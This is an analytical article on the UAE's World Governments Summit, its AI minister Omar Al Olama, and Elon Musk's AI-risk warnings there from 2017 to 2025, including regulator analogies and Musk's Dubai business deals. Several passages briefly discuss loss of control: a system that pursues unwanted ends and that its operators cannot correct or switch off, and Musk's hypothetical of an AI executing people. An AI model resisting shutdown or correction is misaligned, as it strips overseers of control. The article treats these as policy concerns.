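# The UAE's Minister for Artificial Intelligence and the World Governments Summit as Platforms for Debate on AI Risk

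## The summit, its hosts and the risks under discussion

The World Governments Summit is a yearly conference on the future of government that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has held in Dubai since 2013. Technology executives have told presidents and ministers there what they fear from artificial intelligence (AI) and how states should oversee it. The best known are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In October 2017 the UAE appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama as the world's first government minister for AI, and he now also helps run the summit as a vice chair.

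### A state event

The conference began as the Government Summit, a forum on improving public services. Ahead of the fourth edition, in February 2016, the organisers renamed it the World Government Summit and made it a year-round organisation with research reports, development indicators and an award for the best minister in the world, according to Emirates 24|7's *It's 'World Government Summit'*. AI was already one of the subjects planned for the reports. The name was still singular in an April 2022 notice, Dubai Protocol's *Dubai Crown Prince, Dubai Deputy Ruler attend signing of MoUs* (2022), but the organisers' releases for the 2025 edition use "Governments".

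The UAE government organises the event through a dedicated body, the World Governments Summit Organization. Its chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, is the federal minister of cabinet affairs. The foreign ministry helps with the guests. *أكثر من 100 سفير ودبلوماسي يشاركون في اللقاء التنسيقي* (2026), published by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, reports that in November 2026 the ministry and the organisers briefed more than 100 ambassadors and diplomats on registration and the hosting of delegations for the next edition, which runs from 1 to 3 February 2027.

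Who pays for the summit is less clear. *WGS 2026 partners* (Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, 2026) lists the main partners of the 2026 edition. Most are state bodies: Dubai's transport authority, its electricity and water authority, its municipality, the federal telecommunications regulator and the Fund itself. The list also includes the ports company DP World and the telecoms company e&. It gives no sums, so the split between public money and sponsorship remains unknown.

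The organisers counted over 4,500 participants in 2016 and more than 6,250 in 2026, the thirteenth edition. The closing figures for 2026, in the Dubai Media Office's *Guided by the vision of UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid*, include "over 60 heads of state and government and their deputies", more than 500 ministers, representatives of over 150 governments, more than 700 chief executives, and 87 Nobel laureates and other scientists. The press release that appeared as City AM's *World Governments Summit 2027 Date Announced, Following Largest-Ever Global Participation* (2026) leaves out the deputies and gives the figure as 60 heads of state. Dennehy's *Rise of AI is redefining human capabilities, Mohammed Al Gergawi says* reported on the opening day that the organisers expected more than 40 heads of state and government, which is probably closer to the number of actual leaders.

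Many of the sessions are interviews, and an Emirati minister often conducts the large ones on AI. Al Olama questioned Musk by video link in 2025, as a photograph in The National's *World Governments Summit 2025 in Dubai* (2025) shows. A year later Al Olama moderated the session "Where Is AI Heading?" with Joseph Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, according to the state news agency, WAM (2026). Journalists interview other guests. Richard Quest of CNN interviewed the former British prime minister Boris Johnson in 2025 and the head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, in 2026. Leaders also meet offstage, seated in a circle as in a majlis, the traditional Gulf reception room.

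The choice of interviewer affects a session's value as evidence. A minister has reasons to be courteous to a guest of his own government, and he has his own policy to defend. Such a conversation is a good guide to what the guest wanted governments to hear and how an Emirati official chose to reply, but a poor test of whether the guest's claims would hold up under hostile questioning.

### Who decides what in the UAE

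The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each a monarchy with its own ruler and local government. The seven rulers make up the Federal Supreme Council, which has the final say on federal policy, and the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai can each veto its decisions, according to the Abu Dhabi Residents Office's *About Abu Dhabi*. The Council elects a president and a vice president from among its members for five-year terms. The president nominates a prime minister, whom the Council approves, and the prime minister picks the cabinet, according to the UAE Embassy's *Political System & Governance*.

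By custom, the ruler of Abu Dhabi becomes president and the ruler of Dubai becomes vice president and prime minister, which divides the highest offices between the two strongest emirates. The constitution does not require the ruler of Dubai to lead the government. When the federation was founded in 1971, the first prime minister was the Dubai ruler's son. The ruler himself, Sheikh Rashid, took the post in 1979, and his successors have held it since. The present ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, succeeded his brother on 4 January 2006. The Council elected him vice president the next day, according to the UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council*, and he became prime minister that February. According to the reference site Fanack, the emirates usually choose the president and prime minister by consensus, and each emirate keeps considerable powers.

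The ruler of the summit's host city is also the head of the federal government, and the officials under him work at both levels. The two most relevant here are Al Gergawi and Al Olama, of whom Al Gergawi is the more senior. He already chaired the organising committee when the event changed its name in 2016, and he still gives the opening address. Al Olama is a minister of state, a cabinet member who has a portfolio but need not head a full ministry. According to his official UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, he took on the digital economy and remote work in July 2020 and became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023. In Dubai, he is deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation and chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy.

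Listeners can easily confuse these levels. When a minister on stage describes what "the UAE" will do about AI, he may mean a federal rule or a Dubai government programme, which does not commit Abu Dhabi. According to his biography, Al Olama also aims to double the digital economy's share of non-oil output within a decade. He therefore promotes the AI industry and may also regulate it, like many technology ministers elsewhere.

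### What speakers mean by "danger"

Speakers at the summit use a few terms that they seldom define. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI are the usual examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some speakers compare it with an ordinary adult and others with a good specialist in every field, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be forecasting different events. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the ablest humans. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity.

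Harm on that scale could come about in several ways. In misuse, a person uses a system that works as intended to cause harm, such as by writing malicious software or designing a pathogen. In an accident, the harm is unintended, as when a program that manages a power grid misreads its data and blacks out a region. In loss of control, a system pursues ends that its operators do not want, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Accidents and loss of control both begin with unwanted behaviour, so they differ at first only in degree, but after an ordinary accident the operators can still repair the fault.

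Social disruption can occur without any crime or malfunction. AI works exactly as its buyers want, but their combined choices put people out of work or concentrate wealth in a few firms. The disruption may be severe without being catastrophic in the sense above.

Each of these dangers needs a different remedy. Tighter control over who can use a model helps against misuse but does not address unemployment. Retraining workers is a sensible response to disruption, but it does not help with a system that its operators cannot shut down. People who take loss of control seriously tend to ask for more intrusive measures, such as outside inspection of the frontier labs or limits on what they may build.

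Al Olama's remarks in 2026 covered very different kinds of AI risk. In February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said the real challenge was "non-use" as well as misuse, according to WAM's *UAE's co-chairing of AI Impact Summit to strengthen global AI cooperation* (2026). In October he urged countries to agree first on the most extreme risks, beginning with weapons that can decide by themselves to kill, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). In early November he predicted that AI would disrupt "the social and economic fabrics" in the short term but said the long-term effect did not worry him, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026).

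These statements are compatible, but they concern different things. Autonomous weapons can involve misuse, as when a government sends them against civilians, or accident, as when a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank. "Non-use" is the harm of going without AI, rather than a danger of AI itself. It belongs to an opportunity-first framing, the view that failing to adopt AI is the main danger and that rules should come after use and understanding. An official who holds that view and a guest who fears superintelligence can agree on stage that the stakes are high and still want opposite policies.

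### What a speech in Dubai can do

Proposals that guests make at the summit are not binding, because the summit does not negotiate treaties or hold votes. An executive who calls for a new international agency has no power to create one, and a minister who welcomes the idea on stage has not yet put it to his cabinet.

A speaker at the summit can reach hundreds of ministers in half an hour, including some who can draft laws at home. A company would otherwise have to visit them one capital at a time. Political leaders use the stage for the same reason. Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, chose the opening session of the 2026 summit in Dubai to announce that he planned to bar children under 16 from social media, though the ban could only become law in Spain.

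The organisers claim that the summit influences policy as well as providing access. Al Gergawi said after the 2026 edition that the results of earlier ones had helped to shape government policies and strategies in numerous countries. The Dubai Media Office did not name a policy or a country in its account of his remarks, which makes the claim hard to test. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, was more modest in November 2026, when he encouraged the UAE's partners to turn dialogue at the summit into concrete results. Influence on policy is hard to trace even when it exists, because ministers rarely say where they changed their minds. The best available evidence is whether a government or an international body later took up a specific proposal, and on what grounds.

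### Whose interests the summit serves

The organisers say the summit exists to benefit governments everywhere. In 2025 Al Gergawi described it as a platform for leaders, experts and entrepreneurs to "anticipate and shape the future" (Business Wire, *Dubai to Gather More Than 30 Heads of State and Government*). He has also been open about the benefit to the UAE, saying at the close of the 2016 edition that hosting the event "reinforces the UAE's international position" (World Government Summit, 2016).

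Inzamam Rashid, a journalist with the magazine Monocle, made much the same point from outside when he called the event "a masterclass in soft power", meaning influence through attraction instead of force. He meant this mostly as praise, though he also wondered how much of the talk would travel beyond Dubai. The World Governments Summit (2026) reprinted his article on its website. Monocle was not a detached judge, since it ran a café and a radio broadcast at the venue. Monocle's report, *World Governments Summit 2026*, credited Al Gergawi's address with a "sweeping, almost philosophical agenda".

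Human rights organisations have made harsher criticisms, though of other Emirati events. Human Rights Watch (2018) accused the UAE of using the World Tolerance Summit, also in Dubai, to lend "a sheen of respectability to its authoritarian government". Human Rights Watch (2021) made a similar criticism of the Expo world fair, as did Human Rights Watch (2024) of COP28, the United Nations climate conference that Dubai hosted in 2023. In each case the organisation contrasted the image of openness with the imprisonment of critics and the suppression of peaceful dissent.

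How much of this applies to the World Governments Summit is a matter of judgement. The same state hosts it, and Al Gergawi's own words show that reputation is among its aims. But the charge of hypocrisy applies less directly to a conference on better government than to one on tolerance, which the critics found missing.

The concern about free speech applies more readily to the summit. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that attendees at another conference in the UAE had been warned not to criticise the government, and it feared that participants at COP28 would stay silent on crucial issues. If guests at the summit feel the same constraint, they will speak more freely about a future superintelligence than about what the host does with AI today. *The BRIDGE Summit and the Paradox of Digital Freedom in the UAE*, by the European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights, raises that subject in relation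 to a different Emirati conference, on media and AI. It contrasts the promotion of innovation with the state's surveillance of public spaces and its reported use of spyware against activists and journalists.

The World Governments Summit offers its partners entry to high-level networking events and a chance to present themselves as "thought leaders", according to its *Community* page. More than 100 executives and other senior figures attended the partners' meeting in September 2026, where Al Olama called the partners an extension of the summit's role, according to Al Bayan's *القمة العالمية للحكومات ترسخ شراكاتها الاستراتيجية* (2026). Some speakers also do business with their hosts. After the 2026 summit, the organisers publicised deals including a partnership between Dubai's transport authority and Musk's tunnelling firm, The Boring Company, to build a passenger tunnel under the city.

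## Elon Musk's warnings at the summit in 2017, 2023 and 2025

Musk has appeared at the summit three times, on stage in February 2017 and by video link in February of 2023 and 2025. He spoke about the dangers of AI each time, but his advice to governments changed. In 2017 he wanted them to watch researchers closely, and in 2023 he wanted a safety regulator. By 2025 he owned a frontier lab, xAI, and was cutting the American civil service for President Donald Trump. He talked mostly about the cuts that year.

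### 2017: narrow AI, deep AI and aliens

Al Gergawi interviewed Musk on 13 February 2017 in front of Dubai's crown prince and its deputy ruler, according to Dubai Protocol's *In the presence of Hamdan and Maktoum bin Mohammed* (2017). The fullest official account is the World Governments Summit's *Elon Musk* (2018). Al Gergawi asked whether AI was a risk or a benefit, and Musk said it was both. He was not much worried about narrow AI, which performs one function, such as steering a car. He thought "deep" AI, which he also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), was dangerous because it would be "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth". A system that much smarter than everyone fits the usual meaning of superintelligence better than that of AGI.

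The distinction is reasonable, because a self-driving car can kill someone by misreading a road but does nothing except drive. Musk did expect narrow AI to cause job losses. He said that driving employs more people than any other occupation, and that automation could put 12 to 15 per cent of the workforce out of a job within 20 years. Governments, he said, would then have to pay everyone a basic income. He thought it would be harder to give people a sense of purpose once nobody needed their labour, Newsweek reported.

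Musk explained the danger of deep AI by asking the audience to imagine being very confident that superintelligent aliens would arrive in "10 years, 20 years at the most". The comparison is an argument for preparing early, and it doesn't assume that the aliens are evil. People would not know what the aliens wanted, and if they waited for proof of hostility, they might be unable to respond to a far more capable opponent by the time they had it.

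The analogy with aliens exaggerates human helplessness. People would have no say in what aliens were like, but engineers choose an AI system's training data, test early versions and can release the product in stages. This gives them much more influence, though not full control. The analogy is right about the uncertainty, because engineers train modern systems on examples and cannot simply read off how a system will behave in situations the examples did not cover.

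The comparison also assumes that the arrival date is right. Counted from the speech, the window runs from 2027 to 2037, so nobody can yet say that Musk was wrong. In the same interview, he predicted that in about ten years it would be "very unusual" for manufacturers to build cars that were not fully autonomous. That deadline is almost here, and most new cars still need a driver. This is a reason to treat his dates with caution, though it does not refute his forecast about AI. Musk also told the audience that any prediction about life in 50 years would be wrong.

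Al Gergawi asked Musk what advice he had for the 139 governments present. Musk told them to pay close attention to AI and make sure it did not endanger the public. He said scientists can become so engrossed in their work that they do not see where it leads. Newsweek summarised this as a call for regulation, but his quoted words went no further than asking governments to "keep a close eye". He did not say which body should monitor AI or what it should look for. He also did not address the harder problem of giving ministries the legal power to demand information, which they need to monitor private laboratories.

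In July 2017, Musk went further, telling a meeting of American state governors that AI was civilisation's greatest risk and calling for swift government intervention, according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017). International Business Times' *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'* reports that he wanted regulators to tell companies to "just pause and make sure this is safe".

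In the published accounts, Al Gergawi asks questions and does not argue. Some of his questions were light, about alien life and whether Musk wanted to die on Mars. The organisers made Musk's warning the headline of their press release the next day, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (World Government Summit, 2017). The UAE created its post of AI minister eight months later, but the timing does not establish that the speech contributed to that decision.

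### The proposal to merge with machines

Musk also proposed a remedy that did not depend on governments. He thought people could keep up with AI by merging with it, and said that "to some degree, we are already cyborgs." He described the mind as having a primal layer and a thinking layer, the cortex, with phones, search engines and email forming a third, the "digital tertiary layer".

Musk thought the connection to that third layer was too slow. He said computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) The connection was slowest for output, meaning what a person can send to a machine. He said a high-bandwidth interface to the brain would bring about a symbiosis of human and machine, which "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how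 people can keep a much smarter system doing what they want. The usefulness problem is what purpose people have when machines do everything better.

Musk argued that people communicate far more slowly than machines, and that a better interface would make people much faster, which could let them stay useful and in control.

Later research supports the first step. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed information rates in typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that all ran at around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure for typing is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each character, which is low when the next letter is easy to guess. A fast typist who produces ten characters a second, at roughly one bit each, reaches 10 bits per second. Speech is faster, at about 39 bits per second across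 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The rate hardly varies between languages because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable.

The same research counts against the second step. Musk assumed that slow typing and speech hold back a fast mind. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* places the limit in the rate at which a person can form and choose between distinctions that matter to the task. An implant with more electrodes would not raise that rate. Zheng and Meister suggest, half joking, that a person typing through a very advanced brain implant might be about as fast as someone making a phone call. They estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second, so input is not the bottleneck either.

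Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute this limit, arguing that it seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information a person handles. Their objection matters a great deal for someone who wants to move a robotic arm, but it does little for Musk's case, because deciding whether to let an AI system carry out a plan is deliberate thought. By Musk's own numbers, the machine is also 100 billion times faster than people, so making people ten times faster would still leave it 10 billion times faster.

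The more serious problem with the third step is that faster communication does not necessarily give a person more control. A person can stop a very fast machine with a single bit, the off switch, provided the machine obeys. If it does not, sending the order faster changes nothing. A fast link to the brain also works in both directions, so a system with harmful aims would gain a route into its user. Musk did qualify his claim with "maybe". The proposal makes more sense as an answer to the usefulness problem, since an implant might at least help a person work more easily alongside machines.

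Musk had a commercial interest here unrelated to cars. He had already founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and the press reported its existence the following month. Axios' *Elon Musk* reported that he later described the company's purpose as spreading intelligence widely so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it. This concern about who holds power over AI would stand even if the argument about control failed.

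### 2023: a request for a regulator

The second conversation took place on 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers listed it as *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023) and gave it 37 minutes, again with Al Gergawi. Asked how technology would develop, Musk called AI one of the biggest risks to the future of civilisation but said it also had "great, great promise", according to Telangana Today's *AI one of biggest risks to civilisation, warns Elon Musk* (2023). ChatGPT had not surprised Musk, who said AI had been advanced for some time but had lacked an interface that most people could use. He added that much more advanced versions were coming.

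At the 2023 summit, Musk said that governments have bodies to protect the public from unsafe aircraft, cars and medicines, and that "we should have a similar oversight for artificial intelligence" (The National, 2023). He thought regulation might slow AI down a little, and that this could be a good thing.

Musk argued that states should regulate AI because they already regulate products that can kill people, and AI is more dangerous than those products. Few would dispute the first premise. The second was not true of the harm done by early 2023, when cars were killing more than a million people a year worldwide and AI had caused nowhere near as many deaths. It can be true only if one counts harms that have not happened yet, so the argument depends on the earlier points about superintelligence and aliens.

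### What safety regulators do

The regulators of the three industries Musk named differ a good deal in how much they require before a product can be sold, though he spoke of the industries as if they all worked alike.

The rules for aircraft are among the strictest. In the United States, a manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets written standards, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA then certifies the design and separately approves the factory. After the sale, airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The case also exposed a weakness in the certification process, much of which the FAA had left to Boeing employees.

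American car makers don't need approval before selling a new model. They certify themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and the road-safety agency later tests some cars, investigates defects and orders recalls. European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. Medicines need approval in both the United States and Europe. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in three rounds of trials on growing numbers of people. The regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Once the drug is on the market, the regulator collects reports of side effects and can restrict or withdraw it.

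Musk did not say whether he wanted AI regulated "like cars" or "like medicine." Regulating it the way the United States regulates cars would let a lab release a model first and answer for it later, while regulating it like medicine could hold a model back for years.

Parts of the comparison apply well to AI. Chatbot users are no better able to judge whether a chatbot is safe than passengers are to inspect a jet engine. Competition tempts companies in all these industries to cut testing short, and a rule that binds them all reduces the temptation. Regulators have also approved many drugs whose mechanism was unclear, because trials showed what the drugs did. This precedent counters the common objection that nobody can regulate AI because nobody fully understands how it works.

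It works less well for products with no fixed purpose. A drug trial tests one substance for one illness, and an aircraft has a known range of speeds and altitudes. People use a general AI model to write letters, computer code and medical advice, and no set of tests covers everything they might try. Recalls are harder too, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot get back copies that people have downloaded.

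The greatest difficulty in regulating the danger that worried Musk most is timing. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules. That method works only if society can recover from the accidents, so it would suit faulty or misused chatbots but not an irreversible loss of control. Such a loss could also begin in the lab, before there was a product to approve, so a regulator that stepped in only at the point of sale would be too late. To prevent it, a regulator would have to inspect development itself, as nuclear inspectors do. Altman proposed something closer to this in 2024.

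Musk had often clashed with the American securities and road-safety regulators, according to a Reuters report in Israel Hayom, *'AI is one of the greatest risks to the future of civilization'* (2023). His call for regulation could be seen as inconsistent, or as carrying extra weight because he so dislikes being regulated. The second reading is harder to accept given how he treated his own industry. At a closed meeting in September 2023, he warned American senators about risks to civilisation but told them not to worry about self-driving cars, according to Edgerton (2023). This advice followed from his earlier distinction between narrow and deep AI, but it also suited Tesla's interests.

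In Dubai he also warned that too much cooperation between governments could endanger civilisation. Modern Diplomacy's *Dubai Summit* quotes him as saying that "the whole thing may collapse" if the world becomes too much of a single civilisation. This worry is in some tension with his request. He did not ask for a world regulator, but if each country supervises AI separately, a lab can move to the most lenient one. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by agreeing on common minimum standards, which requires a fair amount of the cooperation he distrusted.

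Al Gergawi again mostly asked questions, including one about disinformation on Twitter, which Musk had bought a few months earlier. The published reports mention no Emirati commitment to a regulator or a slowdown. In another session the same day, Dawood Al Hajri, the head of Dubai Municipality, said that adopting AI had become inevitable, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Slow down AI for safety, warns Elon Musk at WGS in Dubai* (2023). His remark, which was not a reply to Musk, was closer to the government's policy than Musk's warning was.

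The following month Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI development. Impakter put the number of signatures at over 31,000, some of them reportedly forged. Musk launched xAI in July, before six months had passed.

### 2025: Grok 3 and the deleted agencies

When Musk made his third appearance, on 13 February 2025, he was running the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Trump was cutting federal staff and spending. He wore a T-shirt that read "Tech Support". Business Today reported that Al Olama interviewed him in a session titled "Boring Cities, AI, and Doge".

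By 2025, AI danger had become one of many topics in Musk's remarks. *Elon Musk calls for the U.S. to 'delete entire agencies'* (Gambrell, 2025) describes references to it scattered among comments on thermonuclear war, foreign policy and the federal bureaucracy. Musk said that if developers designed an AI system to pursue diversity at all costs, it could decide that there were too many men in power "and execute them".

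A familiar worry about loss of control underlies the politics. A system might pursue one instruction to an extreme that nobody intended. Musk had argued since 2023 that developers should avoid this by building AI to seek the truth. Truthfulness would help people supervise a system because they could believe its answers, but a system with accurate beliefs could still have harmful aims.

Musk then promoted xAI's next model, Grok 3. He called it "scary smart" and said it outperformed everything released so far, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). Saseendran (2025) reported in *WGS 2025* that he hoped no rival would ever again be better than Grok. In 2017 he had presented machine intelligence beyond the human level as a reason for governments to pay attention, and in 2023 he had wanted to slow the AI race. Now he was trying to win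 that race and used "scary" as praise for his own model.

He had also become more optimistic about work. He still expected machines to replace most labour, but instead of the basic income he had discussed in 2017, he now predicted a "universal high-income situation", in which humanoid robots made by Tesla and others would produce so much that money might lose its meaning. He did not explain how the income would reach people who did not own the robots.

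Musk made headlines by saying "I think we do need to delete entire agencies", which he compared to weeds that grow back if their roots stay in the ground. This does not directly contradict his 2023 request for an AI regulator. His examples were the American foreign aid agency and the National Endowment for Democracy, and a person can want fewer agencies overall and still want a new one for AI. But he also complained that in America "everything is illegal, and nothing is permitted", according to The National's *Elon Musk says America should 'mind its own business'*. Gambrell, Saseendran and The National all covered the session, and none of them reports that he asked again for an AI regulator, although he had been an outsider in 2023 and now had influence with the president.

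Al Olama asked about the efficiency campaign. Musk also took a question about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, and compared the company to a rainforest charity that had become a lumber business. The reports do not show Al Olama asking what had become of the regulator, or how Musk, as the owner of a frontier lab, would guard against the dangers he described. In its release, *Elon Musk talks ‘tech support’ governance as world leaders champion innovation-driven reforms* (2025), the World Governments Summit presented the session as one about government efficiency.

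### His business in Dubai

Musk had business interests to promote on two of the three occasions. On the morning of his 2017 speech, the ruler of Dubai received him as the chief executive of Tesla, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid receives Tesla Motors Founder and CEO* (2017). During the visit he launched Tesla in the UAE and opened orders for the Model S and Model X, for delivery that summer. The organisers announced the launch at the end of the press release that carried his warning. Diplomatic Courier noted that he also told the summit that networks of tunnels could relieve crowded cities. He founded The Boring Company, which builds tunnels, the same year.

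The tunnels came back in 2025. During that summit Dubai's transport authority and The Boring Company signed a memorandum on the "Dubai Loop", which Musk told the audience would be "like a wormhole". An investor in the company signed for it, and the document only committed the two sides to study the project, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends MoU signing between RTA and The Boring Company* (2025). The plan has changed since then:

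| | February 2025 memorandum | February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Study the project | Begin building a 6.4 km pilot with 4 stations |
| Full route | 17 km, 11 stations | Up to 22.2 km, 19 stations |
| Capacity of the full route | Over 20,000 passengers an hour | About 30,000 passengers a day |
| Estimated cost | None given | About 2 billion dirhams ($545 million) |

The Dubai Media Office's *RTA signs agreement with The Boring Company* (2026) gives the figures for 2026. The route is longer than in the first plan, but its stated daily capacity is only about equal to the first plan's capacity for an hour and a half. Gokulan's *Dubai Loop* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 workers were assembling the boring machine and casting concrete for the tunnel walls.

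In September 2026 the UAE also led a $3 billion funding round that valued The Boring Company at $23 billion, and the company plans more than 150 km of tunnels in the country, as NDTV Profit's *Musk's Tunnel Vision* (2026) reported.

None of this shows that Musk was insincere about AI. Warnings of catastrophe do not help sell cars or tunnels, and he could have left them out. He also held these views before he had deals in Dubai. In 2015 he and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed a public letter on the dangers of AI. The deals are more relevant to how he treated his hosts. In 2025 he told an audience in an autocratic state that America should stop pushing for regime change, a message that carried no risk for him there.

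Musk's AI business is more relevant to the warnings. GZERO Media (2023) remarked that he had long "played it both ways", warning about AI while investing in it. A slowdown in 2023 would have given a latecomer time to catch up with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), he predicted in October 2024 that AI would need only about three more years to go from matching one human to matching all humans combined. xAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $40 billion at the time, and such a forecast can attract investors as well as frighten governments.

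Musk's work on AI does not settle whether he fears it. Someone who truly feared AI might still build it, believing that others would do so anyway and less carefully, and a cynic might do the same. A better test would be whether he accepts a rule that burdens xAI while its competitors are free to ignore it. Whether or not Musk is sincere, the case for a regulator depends on how dangerous AI is and whether inspectors could catch the danger in time.

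## The creation of the AI minister's post in October 2017

On 19 October 2017, eight months after Musk's first appearance at the summit, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced a new federal cabinet in a series of tweets. Omar Al Olama, who was 27 and already helped run the summit, became a minister of state with the new AI portfolio. He still holds it, and his responsibilities have since grown, mainly in digital government and the digital economy. No published rule gives him power over the companies that build the most capable AI models.

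### From a strategy to a minister

The prime minister had launched a national AI strategy on 16 October, three days before the reshuffle, according to Khaleej Times' *The UAE seeks to be a major hub for developing AI techniques* (2017). He described AI as the next stage of a programme to digitise the state, which had begun with electronic services 16 years earlier and moved on to "smart government" in 2013. The government expected AI to cut costs, potentially by 50 per cent, by reducing paperwork and simplifying transactions, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

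Safety was a small part of the plan. The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* covers nine fields, including transport, health and space, and its goals are mostly to lower costs and improve services. The harms it proposes to reduce are road accidents and chronic disease, which AI is supposed to help prevent. But the last of its five themes includes a government law on the safe use of AI. The foreign ministry's text also promised a legal framework with the safest standards for people and machines working together.

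Al Olama was already an insider when he was appointed. He had sat on the summit's executive committee since 2014 and had spent just over a year as deputy director of the government's Future Department, according to TahawulTech. He was also the summit's managing director. Sheikh Mohammed credited him with leading both the AI strategy and the latest summit, where Musk spoke, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Prime Minister Announces Cabinet Reshuffle*. His degree is in business administration. A minister who coordinates other departments does not need to be an engineer, but he will depend on advisers to assess frontier labs' claims about their models.

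The same reshuffle created posts for food security and advanced sciences, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces UAE Cabinet reshuffle* reported. The advanced sciences post went to Sara Al Amiri, who was 30 and led the science team of the UAE's mission to Mars. In 2016 the government had appointed ministers of state for happiness and tolerance. The UAE often uses cabinet titles to announce its priorities, and appointing a minister of state is an easy way to do so.

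Sheikh Mohammed said he wanted the UAE to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Being prepared could mean being ready for dangers as well as opportunities, and the danger he mentioned was unemployment. He predicted that advanced technology would create new jobs but make half of existing ones redundant within ten years, a far more drastic forecast than Musk's at the summit. With less than a year left, nothing close to that has happened. Sheikh Mohammed gave the task of preparing workers to a different minister, who took on a new portfolio for advanced skills.

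### The minister's account and the question of Musk's influence

Al Olama explained the origin of his post in a 2023 interview with TIME. He said social media and self-driving cars had shown the country's leaders where AI was heading. They wanted to be ready for "the positives as well as the negatives of AI" rather than react to a technology shaped by other people's decisions. They also needed someone to look at AI across the whole government and make sure its bodies coordinated.

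He admitted that he had at first thought the UAE could do a lot on its own. By 2023 he was certain that no country could govern AI alone, and he wanted a global treaty that included everyone. He worried that bad actors moved faster than governments, and cited a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly moved the American stock market. He also wanted a body like the United Nations, in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would establish what the most advanced systems could do. It would give governments better information, but he did not mention inspectors or a power to stop dangerous projects.

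No source establishes that the speech led to the post. Al Olama did not mention Musk in the interview, and neither the foreign ministry's account of the strategy nor the reports of the appointment in The National, GovInsider and TahawulTech mention him.

Musk's speech may still have had some influence. Al Olama was running the summit when Musk spoke there, and he worked in the ministry of Al Gergawi, who interviewed Musk. Both men knew of the warning. But the organisers had planned reports on AI a year before Musk came, and the strategy grew out of the government's earlier digital programmes. Musk had asked governments to monitor AI closely, whereas the UAE planned to put AI into every government service. The speech may have drawn attention to AI, but it does not explain the new minister's duties.

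### What the duties cover

The UAE Government (2025) lists three main responsibilities for Al Olama, none of which concerns AI safety: improving government performance by investing in AI and applying it in various sectors, raising the digital economy's contribution to national output, and strengthening the country's reputation for remote work.

His UAE Cabinet biography presents "strong governance" and "effective regulation" as things that make the country a good place to test AI. Good rules can attract companies because investors want to know what the law allows. But a minister who values rules for that reason will tend to favour those that companies find convenient, and has less reason to adopt one that drives a company away, even where the danger to the public would justify it.

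The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, the longer plan that followed his appointment, has the same priorities. In his foreword, Al Olama described the job as "a new remit without pre-existing boundaries and constraints". Governance is the last of the plan's eight objectives. The order may not be a ranking, but most of the others are about attracting companies, talent and investment. The measures under the eighth objective include a national review of governance and an intergovernmental panel on AI.

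The foreword promises up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth, equal to a 26 per cent rise in output. Officials calculated this by assuming that every industry would automate as much as it could with the technology of the time. The figure is therefore an upper limit, since few industries automate everything they can. The consultancy PwC used a different method and reached a similar total of 353 billion dirhams by 2030.

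The strategy also calls for the government to try AI in real services first, learn from any unintended consequences and then write practical guidelines. According to the strategy, this experience would be an advantage in policy discussions, which can easily fall into "abstract or implausible science fiction". Al Olama has since defended regulating late with a comparison to the printing press.

This method is sensible for a program that adjusts bus timetables, because officials can see and correct its mistakes. Like learning from air crashes, it is of little help against an irreversible loss of control.

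### Councils, guidelines and a charter

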